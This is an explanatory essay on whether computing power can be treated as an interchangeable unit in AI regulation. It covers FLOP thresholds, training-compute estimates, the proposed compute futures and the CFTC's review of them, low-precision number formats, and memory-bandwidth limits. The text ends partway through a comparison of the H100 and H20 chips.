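# Is compute a fungible commodity for the purposes of AI governance?

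## What compute is and why rules count it

Compute, short for computing power, is one of the main inputs to artificial intelligence, alside data and algorithms. The word can mean either the chips and machines that run AI systems or the amount of calculation they carry out, such as in training a model. Lawmakers have used both senses. The European Union places extra duties on developers of models whose training took more than a set number of operations, and US export rules restrict the sale of chips above a set performance. Such rules express compute as a single number and treat every unit as equal. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the hardware works and what a given rule adds up.

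### From chip to cluster

Training a modern AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, and AI chips are built to do this very fast. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes Google's AI chip, the TPU, as little more than a core for multiplying matrices with a stack of fast memory attached. The graphics processing units (GPUs) made by Nvidia, which dominates the market, have the same two basic parts.

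To multiply two matrices, a chip repeatedly copies a piece of each from its main memory into a small store beside the arithmetic units, multiplies the pieces, and writes the result back. It fetches the next pieces while multiplying the current ones. If data arrives too slowly, the arithmetic units sit idle, so a chip's memory bandwidth (how many bytes per second it can move between memory and the arithmetic units) matters as well as its arithmetic speed. NVIDIA lists 80 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100, the chip that policy papers commonly use as a yardstick.

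One chip has far too little memory for a large model. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers learned in training. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than ten H100s can hold, and training needs additional memory. Developers therefore split the work across many chips, which must constantly exchange results.

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a working cluster of modest size, with 63 servers that each hold eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 504 chips in all. Inside a server, the chips communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, at 1.8 terabytes per second per chip, or 0.9 in each direction. Between servers, data travels over InfiniBand, a type of high-speed network, at 3.2 terabits per second per server, or about 0.05 terabytes per second per chip in each direction. During training, all 63 servers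 must repeatedly combine the corrections they have computed for the model's parameters, so one slow server stalls the entire job.

A cluster is a set of chips networked closely enough to work on one job. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) defines the word a little more loosely, as any amount of compute that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. It adds that AI clusters typically sit in large data centres, because communicating over distance reduces efficiency. Frontier clusters are much bigger than the 504-chip example. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, and in July 2024 the AI company xAI reached 100,000 at its site in Memphis.

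### Operations, speed and chip-hours

The usual unit of computing work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one elementary step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that the computer stores in a form of scientific notation. FLOP measure the amount of work done, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure how fast a chip or a cluster can do it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the quantity of compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. The spelling can confuse newcomers, since chip makers write "teraFLOPS" for trillions of operations per second, while many research papers write "FLOPs" for the plural of FLOP.

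*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, and a thousand of them perform a thousand times as many.

The third unit is the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip in use for one hour, however much computation it does. It is a natural unit for renting chips and keeping accounts, but it is the hardest of the three to compare across machines. At peak speed, an A100 performs about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour and an H100 about 3.6 × 10^18, so a developer who reports a million GPU-hours without naming the chip discloses little about how much computation was done.

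The H100 figure is based on a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s. NVIDIA's specification lists almost twice that for 16-bit numbers, 1,979 teraFLOPS, but only with sparsity, a technique in which half the model's numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. Without sparsity the peak is 989 teraFLOPS, the value that regulators and most analysts use.

### How to estimate a training run

There are two common ways to find out how many FLOP a model took to train. One starts from the model. Developers feed it text in small pieces called tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, the rule of thumb is:

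training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) explains where the six comes from. When the model reads a token and makes its prediction (the forward pass), each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations, so it adds four per parameter to the forward pass's two. *Truncate or Not?* (2026), a study of models that run the same layers several times, still starts from two operations forward and four back.

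The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the same formula to a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The result is 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares the tokens in a text with one another. The compute this takes grows with the length of the text, but for ordinary lengths the omission is small. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 by a detailed count, a gap of about 6%. Mixture-of-experts models need a larger correction. They use only some of their parameters for each token, so the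 formula should count only those active parameters.

The other method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed, and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed actually achieved. For a language model that took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s, the European Commission assumes 50% utilisation and arrives at about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods give similar answers when the developer has disclosed all the inputs, and typically agree within a factor of two even when an analyst has to guess some of them. Because the thresholds are a factor of ten apart, an error of that size is tolerable for most models, but not for one close to a threshold.

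The hardware method also works in reverse, converting a number of operations into a number of chips. One figure that recurs in American policy is 10^26 FLOP. An H100 with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and a utilisation of 40% performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 per hour. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million GPU-hours. A developer who wanted to finish in 100 days (2,400 hours) would need roughly 29,000 chips.

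The 40% is a fairly favourable assumption. It matches the 38–43% that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 on H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), but other developers have reported lower figures. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a model trained with about 250,000 GPU-hours, mostly on A100s, gives an average of around 21%, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the same figure for steady running on Nvidia's recent B300 chips. At 21%, the run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 132 million H100-hours, or some 55,000 chips running for the same hundred days.

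### Why regulators chose it

A regulator who wants to single out the most powerful AI models could consider, for example, what the models can do, how many people use them, or who built them. Compute has practical advantages over most of these criteria, the first being that it can be measured. Sastry and colleagues contrast it with the other inputs to AI. Anyone can easily copy a dataset or an algorithm, and a team's talent is hard to quantify. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, and while one developer is using a chip, nobody else can use the same capacity. Very few companies make the most advanced chips, which gives governments a small number of places to intervene. For training runs, the European Commission points out that a total in FLOP combines the size of the model and the amount of training data into one number, so regulators can set one threshold instead of two.

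Outsiders can check that number, at least roughly. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and can confirm this without seeing the model's design or training data. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators partly for this reason.

Compute is also expensive, so a rule that applies only above a high compute threshold will not cover universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million and one of 10^25 about $7 million, assuming that a developer can rent an H100 for $1.80 an hour. The $70 million figure looks low. At $1.80 an hour, the 69 million GPU-hours calculated above would cost about $125 million. For the bill to be $70 million, the chips would have to run at around 70% of their 10^15 peak, which is above the 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues give as the normal range. Most organisations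 could not afford even the lower sum.

Developers can also estimate compute before training, because they have to reserve chips and plan the run in advance. Tests of what a model can do have to wait until there is a model to test, and the number of users only becomes clear after release. The Commission therefore expects developers to estimate total compute before the main training run begins, and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate crosses the EU's threshold.

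Compute matters for governance because it is related to what a model can do. Researchers have found regularities, called scaling laws, between training compute and the size of a model's prediction errors. More compute, used well, gives smaller errors, and models with smaller errors tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the correlations between compute and error, error and capability, and capability and risk are all imperfect, and they call the result a "very crude proxy". They defend it as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look.

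### Two families of rule

Rules that count compute are of two kinds. Model thresholds apply to a model based on the total FLOP used to train it, such as the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act. Capacity rules apply to a chip, cluster or data centre based on what it can do, whether or not anyone has used it. Export controls on chips are the best-known example of a capacity rule.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on returning to office, set thresholds for both total training compute and computing capacity. It required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any cluster in a single data centre with fast enough networking and a capacity above 10^20 operations per second. At 10^15 FLOP/s per H100, the capacity threshold corresponds to about 100,000 chips. A cluster of that size, running at 40% utilisation,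 would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days.

A model threshold adds together operations that different chips may have performed in different months and in different number formats. A capacity rule adds together the speeds of chips that may differ in memory and may not be able to work on the same job. Each total is useful only if the units it combines are interchangeable in the respects that matter to the rule's purpose.

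## What "fungible" means, and whether the compute market shows it

A good is fungible for a given purpose if its units can replace one another without loss or adjustment. Money is the usual example. Someone who lends a friend a ten-dollar bill does not mind getting a different bill back, but a collector who lent one with a rare serial number would mind, because the collector wants the bill for something other than spending. Whether compute is fungible also depends on what it is used for.

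Four purposes come up in AI governance, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

| Sense | Test | What passing would mean for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting | Do the units add up to a meaningful total? | Operations on different chips sum to one figure for a training run |
| Exchange | Will buyers and sellers accept any unit at the same price, without adjustment? | An hour on one chip sells for the same as an hour on another |
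| Use | Can one unit do another's job in production? | A developer can train the same model equally well on either of two sets of chips |
| Regulation | Can a rule treat all units alike and still achieve its aim? | A limit on operations or chip speed catches the models or clusters that lawmakers had in mind |

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Crude oil and electricity, the goods people most often compare with compute, each pass some of the tests and fail others.

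### Two familiar commodities

Crude oil passes the accounting test, because a barrel is 42 US gallons whatever the grade, and statisticians add up barrels worldwide. But crude varies in density and sulphur content, and heavy, high-sulphur oil usually sells at a discount, so different grades fail the exchange test. They often also fail the use test, because a refinery designed for light oil cannot easily switch to heavy.

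Whether oil passes the regulation test depends on the rule. A rule on the size of the containment wall around a storage tank can treat all barrels alike, because a barrel of heavy oil takes up as much room as a barrel of light oil when it spills. A rule requiring a country to hold emergency stocks might fail if it did the same, because the stored oil could be a grade that local refineries can't process.

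Electricity is interchangeable in use only at a given place and time. A kilowatt-hour from a coal plant boils a kettle as well as one from a wind farm, but a kilowatt-hour at three in the morning is a poor substitute for one at six in the evening, and prices vary by hour and region. Even when coal and wind power are interchangeable in use, a rule to limit carbon emissions would fail if it treated them alike.

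Both goods nevertheless have large futures markets. A future is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. Transformer's *Will bets on price of compute help or harm AI economy* points out that an oil future specifies a grade of crude, a place and a delivery date, and that any barrel meeting those terms is as good as another. It adds that compute has no settled equivalent.

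### The regulator's doubts

In 2026 several exchanges tried to create a futures market for compute, which tested whether compute is fungible in the exchange sense. In August the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures exchanges in the United States, published its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. The CFTC's preliminary view was that compute may not yet have certain characteristics of the commodities that normally underlie such contracts, "including fungibility, standardization, and sufficient liquidity" (enough trading for people to buy and sell easily).

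The CFTC gives several reasons. The market is fragmented, and most prices are set in private deals, so there is little price data. Buyers and sellers have yet to agree on what the commodity is. It could be an hour on a rented chip, or a quantity of tokens processed by an AI model. A few dominant companies may be able to influence prices. Prices also vary widely between providers, regions and types of contract.

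Most of this concerns how people sell compute rather than what the chips can do. Two identical H100s could rent for very different prices for any of these reasons. Carmen Li, who runs the price-data company Silicon Data, similarly says in CME Group's announcement of its futures (2026) that two companies buying the same capacity "could pay wildly different prices". Compute can therefore fail the exchange test even where it would pass the use test.

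The CFTC asks how far units of compute are fungible across producers without adjustment and, if they are not, "what quality or grade adjustments are necessary to foster fungibility". This wording implies that fungibility is a matter of degree and that a market can create it. Nineteenth-century exchanges created it for farm products. According to a 1982 Supreme Court opinion that the CFTC quotes, they traded graded goods on standard terms for quantity, quality, delivery and payment, so only price was left to negotiate.

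Lawyers have read the request in slightly different ways. Willkie's *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down* (2026) stresses that the CFTC is gathering information and proposes no new rules. Sidley's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) takes the questions as a sign that the agency is prepared to act afterwards, and calls the definition of the commodity a threshold issue. The agency's chairman, Michael Selig, supports a compute derivatives market. Markets Media's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing Compute Derivatives* (2026) quotes him as saying that America cannot win the AI race without "a robust derivatives market for compute". His support makes the doubts in the request harder to dismiss as bureaucratic caution.

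### How the proposed futures work

The proposal furthest along comes from CME Group, which runs some of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, and Silicon Data, which publishes indexes of AI chip rental prices. They plan one futures contract for Nvidia's H100 chip and another for the newer B200. According to CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip running for an average month. Traders would quote prices in dollars per GPU-hour and could choose any of the next 36 months.

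*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses a spot price of $2.40 for an hour on an H100. At that price, one contract, which covers 730 hours, is worth $1,752. A company that rents out H100s and fears that prices will fall could sell a contract at $2.40. If the index stands at $2.00 when the contract ends, the company gains 40 cents an hour, or $292, which makes up for the lower rent it earns on one chip that month. An AI developer worried about rising prices would buy contracts instead. It would need about 95,000 contracts to fix the price of compute for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes 69 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation.

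The two sides settle in cash, based on the index, without delivering any computing time. This matters for fungibility because a contract for delivery would have to specify which servers, networks and locations the buyer must accept. The CFTC expects most compute derivatives to be cash-settled at first because delivery is difficult in practice. A cash-settled contract can use an average price across many different rentals, although somebody still has to decide which rentals to include and how to adjust for their differences.

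CME and Silicon Data treat the H100 and the B200 separately because an hour on each buys a different amount of computing. The B200 is faster and has more memory, but how much more work it does depends on the job. A single index would need a conversion rate between the two. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) reports that the companies' May 2026 plan used a Standardized Compute Unit, equal to an hour of 16-bit computation on an H100, with preset coefficients for converting hours on other chips. The August specifications contain no such unit, and each contract counts hours on its own chip.

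Differences between chips would be little obstacle to fungibility if everyone accepted a fixed conversion rate, as they accept four quarters for a dollar, but the right rate differs from buyer to buyer. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) describes a customer who would prefer to rent B200s but would accept more hours on more H100s at a slightly lower total price. Another customer, whose model needs the B200's memory, might want a much bigger discount or refuse altogether. No one can set the rate for an open market, but a single seller can set its own. In China, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, the company DataCanvas already bills for computing at centres it owns or manages in units of 312 teraFLOPS, the peak output of an A100, for one hour.

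Chmiel (2026), in *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*, notes that CME and two rivals, Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) and Architect, are building on different price benchmarks. ICE works with the startup Ornn, while Architect uses an index from Compute Desk. According to Transformer, that index starts from private rental transactions, adjusts them for configuration and location, and converts them to a standard rental. The CFTC asks about grade adjustments of this kind.

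Adjustments may be necessary even between chips of the same model. Transformer reports research by Silicon Data in which the performance of rented Nvidia GPUs varied by up to 38% in real-world conditions. Carl Anthony, whose startup Symmetric Research is trying to define a standard compute unit, told Transformer that buyers have to look at the whole data centre, including its memory, networking, cooling and software. If so, even an index for a single chip model averages over goods of uneven quality.

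### Is compute the new oil?

In CME's announcement, Pete Keavey, its head of energy products, compares compute to oil, which "evolved from spot trading into a global derivatives market". He says the new contracts will turn compute into a standardised, tradable commodity, which suggests that it is not one yet. Brett Harrison, who runs Architect, told Semafor in *The future of AI is an AI futures market* that the aim is to create a counterpart to West Texas Intermediate, the grade of American crude that, along with Brent from the North Sea, became a benchmark for world oil in the 1980s and 1990s.

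Benchmark pricing is the most persuasive part of the analogy between compute and oil. Most of the world's oil is neither West Texas Intermediate nor Brent, but traders can price other grades at a premium or discount to one of them. They could price other chips against an H100 index in the same way, even though the chips are not identical.

A lot of money is also at stake. Federico Bandi's *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing* (2026), which the CFTC cites, estimates that the AI chips installed by the end of 2025 provide services worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year, or 1.4% to 4.0% of US GDP. The threefold range suggests how hard it is to value a unit of compute. Rents are also volatile enough to give companies good reason to want insurance. Ornn data quoted by Semafor show the price of an H100 rising 63% within a month.

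The main reply is that nobody can store compute. If a chip sits idle for an hour, that hour of computing is lost. This affects how futures prices behave. For a good that keeps, the price for later delivery cannot stay far above today's price plus the cost of waiting:

futures price ≤ price today + interest + storage costs

If the futures price rose above that level, traders could buy oil now, store it and sell a future for a guaranteed profit. Their trades would soon close the gap. No one can store an H100-hour, so today's rent doesn't cap the price for next March in this way, and an hour in March is in effect a different good from an hour today.

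Li told Semafor that compute resembles both oil and electricity because all three are essential, volatile, and hard to store or transport. Electricity seems the closer match, since oil companies routinely store crude in tanks. The CFTC makes a similar comparison, citing a 2012 document of its own on the need to use electric power as it is generated. Electricity also shows that something hard to store can have a futures market, but such a market is not guaranteed. Transformer recalls that the energy company Enron tried and failed to turn internet bandwidth, which is just as perishable, into a tradable commodity.

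Compute also becomes outdated, unlike oil. A barrel of a given grade will do the same job in 2029 as in 2026, whereas an H100 will by then be competing with several newer generations of chip. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) treats reserved capacity as a claim on a good that cannot be stored and that becomes obsolete on a known schedule. It also includes the risk that the seller will go bankrupt before providing the capacity.

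The structure of the industry also makes compute prices hard to measure. A handful of very large cloud companies own much of the supply. Semafor reports that Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, which backs Silicon Data, has said these companies benefit from opaque and bundled prices. Neither Silicon Data nor Ornn can see the contracts between the biggest players, so both rely on prices from "neoclouds", smaller firms that specialise in renting out AI chips. Even those prices may mislead. David Wender of Symmetric Research told Transformer that a provider could report a high price for its GPUs while quietly discounting storage in the same package.

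An earlier attempt to trade computing power failed because capacity was hard to standardise. The Economist's *How to turn compute into a financial asset* (2026) describes the Deutsche Börse Cloud Exchange, which launched in 2014 so that firms could buy and sell spare cloud capacity, and closed in 2016. The exchange's chief executive, Randolf Roth, said that standardising ordinary processors proved too difficult and that combining different types of capacity cost too much. The exchange is an imperfect precedent for the new contracts, because it sold real capacity and had to make one provider's product work in place of another's. The new contracts avoid that task by settling in cash, so their success would be much weaker evidence that hardware is interchangeable than the cloud exchange's success would have been.

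### The launch slips

CME planned to open trading on 5 October 2026, subject to review by the CFTC. In August, Bautzer (2026) reported in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, had questioned the long review when Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered a similar product. In September, Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that approval would not come in time for the October date.

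*Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the CFTC extended its review to 9 November, citing "novel or complex issues" and its open consultation. On 23 October, *CME on Track for Record Year* (Basar, 2026) reported that Duffy still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later". The CFTC does not appear to have announced a decision since.

The consultation closed on 20 October with more than 100 responses, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026). *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives* (Lai, 2026) reports that Ornn, which has an obvious interest in the outcome, argued that existing law is adequate if the CFTC applies it flexibly. The Hyperliquid Policy Center, an advocacy group, also favours the contracts. EconoTimes reports that the group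 wants the CFTC to allow several competing indexes and points to electricity, natural gas and Brent crude as models. But the group accepts that an index may move differently from the rents a particular company pays or collects. Supporters' case for compute futures therefore does not depend on compute being uniform.

### From prices to rules

The success or failure of compute futures would not settle whether compute-based regulation is sound. Success would not show that compute is a commodity and that rules can count it as one, nor would failure show that a threshold in FLOP makes no sense.

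A futures contract is useful to a company when the contract's price moves with the price the company pays or earns. In the simplest model, if the correlation between the two prices is ρ, the best available hedge removes a share ρ² of the variance in the price the company faces, or 81% for a correlation of 0.9. The underlying goods don't have to do the same work. Aircraft can't fly on crude oil, but airlines can use crude oil futures to protect themselves against expensive jet fuel because the two prices tend to rise and fall together. Similarly, H100 futures might protect a company that rents B200s, even if it could not run its model on H100s.

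The remaining risk is called basis risk. Suppose the company in the earlier example sells an H100 future at $2.40, and the index rises to $2.60 while local competition pushes its own rent down to $2.10. The company would lose $146 on the contract and $219 in rent. This could happen even if its chips were identical to every other H100 in the index.

Futures can also fail for reasons unrelated to fungibility. Pork belly futures traded on CME from 1961 to 2011. According to Transformer, they disappeared because people began eating bacon all year round and its price became more predictable. Pork bellies were still as interchangeable as before. Compute futures could fail because the large cloud companies don't take part, or because the CFTC decides that the indexes are too easy to manipulate.

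The markets and the laws measure compute in different units. CME's contracts use GPU-hours, the EU's AI Act uses FLOP, and US export controls use chip speed. *Learn With Me*, a guide from the investment firm Social Capital, mentions FLOP as a possible unit of trade but notes that no one has written a formula for converting between chip generations. The hourly price of one kind of chip doesn't show whether operations on different chips add up to a meaningful total, which is the accounting question behind a model threshold.

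An index of rents is also limited for capacity rules, which depend more on use, because it draws on the smaller public market, while frontier developers build their own data centres or negotiate private deals. Large training runs also require thousands of interconnected chips, with extra spending on networks, power and cooling, as *GATE* (2025) points out in its economic model of AI automation. We therefore cannot tell from the rent of a single H100 what a cluster of 30,000 would cost, let alone what it could train.

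A public price would still help regulators estimate whom a threshold will affect. If an H100-hour costs $2.40 instead of the $1.80 that Heim and Koessler assumed, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs a third more, or about $166 million.

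## When two operations are not equal: number formats, memory and utilisation

The price of a chip-hour does not show whether operations add up to a meaningful total. They may not, even on a single H100. The chip can multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, yet each multiplication counts as one operation. On some jobs it also runs at less than 1% of its peak speed, because numbers do not arrive from memory fast enough.

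### Number formats

Computers store a floating-point number as a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a mantissa that holds its digits. BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the mantissa. The usual 4-bit format uses one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the mantissa, so it can represent only zero and the values 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, positive or negative.

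A 4-bit number can take so few values that it would be useless without scaling. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes NVFP4, a format that divides each matrix into blocks of 16 numbers and gives each block its own scale factor, chosen so that the largest number becomes 6. If the largest number is 0.03, the scale factor is 0.005. A value of 0.011 in the same block becomes 2.2, which the chip rounds to 2 and later reads back as 0.010. A value of 0.001 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. Including the 8-bit scale factor, NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits per number. MXFP4, an industry standard, uses blocks of 32 and coarser scale factors, so it loses more detail.

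Chips compute faster with shorter numbers because they have fewer bits to move and because the circuits that multiply them are smaller, so more fit on a chip. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of FP4 training* (2025), hardware went from 16 bits in 2016 to 8 in 2022 and 4 in 2025, and each halving often doubled the speed of matrix multiplication. Nvidia's GB200 is twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16 and four times as fast in 4 bits, while the newer GB300 is six times as fast in 4 bits as in 16. Shortening only one of the two numbers being multiplied may not help. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek notes that existing chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers.

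In its guidance, the European Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision". At peak speed, an hour of 4-bit work on a GB300 therefore adds six times as much to a model's total as an hour of 16-bit work. A developer who switches to a shorter format reaches the same total for a given model sooner and more cheaply.

The number format still matters when estimating the total from hardware records. In the Commission's example, 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s at 50% utilisation come to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming 16-bit arithmetic. Training in 8 bits at the same utilisation would double that to 1.3 × 10^24. The Commission expects estimates to be accurate to within 30%, so a log of GPU-hours is not precise enough unless it records the number format. For chips that run several formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak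 speed of the shortest format, which tends to overestimate the total.

Comparisons of computing capacity over time have the same problem. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) ranks machines by their speed in 16-bit formats, which 92% of the machines in its data support, and acknowledges that this measure misses the gains companies have made by moving to shorter formats.

### Training in 8 and 4 bits

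Counting operations equally makes sense for a model threshold only if a lower-precision operation contributes about as much to the finished model as a higher-precision one. This holds for the older 32-bit and 16-bit formats. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained in 32 bits performs only marginally better than one trained in 16 bits with the same number of FLOP. The evidence on 8-bit and 4-bit training is more recent.

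Developers now use 8-bit arithmetic for very large models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for any one token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek lists the base model as mostly 8-bit. The finished version stores its expert parameters, which only some tokens use, in 4 bits. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25, before adding attention or the later stages of training. This estimate does not adjust for number format, but DeepSeek does adjust for it when comparing the compute needed to run V4 and its predecessor, which it reports in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs" (FP8 is 8-bit floating point).

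The longest series of experiments on 4-bit training comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips and has an interest in the result. In a 2025 report, Nvidia compared two versions of a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, one with most of its matrix multiplications in 4 bits and the other trained in 8 bits. The 4-bit model's loss (the measure of its prediction errors) was within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model was about three points behind on coding, which Nvidia suspects is due to noisy tests.

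That run took only about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Nvidia has since trained two much larger models in 4 bits. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 12 billion active parameters trained on 25 trillion tokens, or about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 55 billion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, two-thirds of the EU threshold.

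Training Ultra a second time in 16 bits would have been very expensive, so Nvidia used a cheaper comparison. It copied the partly trained model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched the copies to 16 bits, and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. The gap in loss between the 4-bit run and these copies averaged less than 0.4%. The copies are an imperfect substitute for a model trained in 16 bits throughout, because they started from parameters learned in 4 bits, though earlier work had found that such a switch recovers most of the lost accuracy. Training became unstable late in the run, and the 16-bit copy became unstable too, which suggests that the number format was not the cause.

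None of these models used 4 bits for everything. Nvidia kept the last 15% of Ultra's layers in a longer format, along with several other sensitive parts. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with all layers in 4 bits, and it broke down after about 300 billion tokens. When they kept the last 15% of layers in 16 bits, the model completed a trillion tokens with a final loss less than 1.2% above that of a 16-bit model. For a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the gap was under 0.81%. They also found that the ranking of different 4-bit methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short experiments are a poor guide to frontier training.

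Counting the training steps needed to reach a fixed loss comes closer to giving an exchange rate between operations than measuring a gap in loss does. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), researchers at the chipmaker AMD, did this for a 20-billion-parameter model in *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*. An earlier 4-bit method needed 20% more steps than 16-bit training. Their improved method, which stops parameters from switching back and forth between two neighbouring 4-bit values, needed 5% more. Since each step involves the same number of operations, a 4-bit operation was worth about 0.83 of a 16-bit one with the earlier method and 0.95 with the new one.

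These ratios are rough. The AMD team checked the loss only every 768 steps, or 5% of the 16-bit run, so the true penalty could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 10%. They also simulated 4-bit arithmetic on chips that do not support it, so the experiment measured accuracy but not speed. Still, a penalty of 5% to 20% is small compared with the tenfold gap between the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds.

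The saving in time is smaller than the hardware figures imply. If 15% of a model's arithmetic stays in 16 bits, a chip that is four times as fast in 4 bits finishes the whole job at most 2.8 times as fast:

1 / (0.15 + 0.85 / 4) ≈ 2.8

A sixfold advantage falls to 3.4-fold. Methods that protect accuracy also add high-precision calculations, which can become a bottleneck and reduce the speed-up, according to *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026), a study of 4-bit training on Huawei's AI chips.

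Even shorter formats could make it unclear what counts as an operation. Erben and colleagues discuss BitNet, an experimental type of model with one-bit parameters, which replaces most multiplications with additions. Based on the energy this saves, they calculate that the formula for training compute might change from 6 × parameters × tokens to 0.16 × parameters × tokens. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then count as 2.7 × 10^24. But the new formula comes from dividing by 38, which is a ratio of energy use rather than numbers of operations, and an addition is still an operation however little energy it uses. Their other recommendation, to count the operations that the chip actually performs, fits the Commission's rule better.

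### When memory sets the speed

Engineers use the roofline model, named after the shape of its graph, to work out when memory bandwidth limits a chip's speed:

attainable FLOP/s = the lesser of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

A job's arithmetic intensity, or operations per byte, is the number of arithmetic operations it performs for each byte the chip moves to or from its main memory. The H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so a job needs about 295 operations per byte to reach the peak. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of jobs with fewer operations per byte.

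Training normally exceeds this threshold easily. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations. With 16-bit (two-byte) numbers, reading both matrices and writing the result moves 6n² bytes, so the chip does n/3 operations per byte. For n = 8,192, the width of Nemotron 3 Ultra's layers, that is about 2,700. The matrices are this large because a developer trains on thousands of tokens at a time, and the chip can use each parameter it fetches for all of them.

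Running a trained model, known as inference, has two phases that place very different demands on a chip. In the first phase, the model can process all the tokens in the user's prompt together, much as in training, and arithmetic is again usually the limit. In the second, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For each token, the chip has to read every active parameter from memory and use it for only one multiplication and one addition. At two bytes per parameter, that is one operation per byte. At that ratio, an H100 can perform only 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.3% of its peak.

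### The H100 and the H20

Nvidia's H20, which it designed for sale in China under US export controls, shows how much this can matter. The H20 has far less arithmetic speed than the H100 but slightly more memory and memory bandwidth. The table compares the two chips at 16 bits. The last two rows are theoretical limits calculated from the specifications.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 148 trillion FLOP/s |
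| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Operations per byte needed to reach the peak | 295 | 37 |
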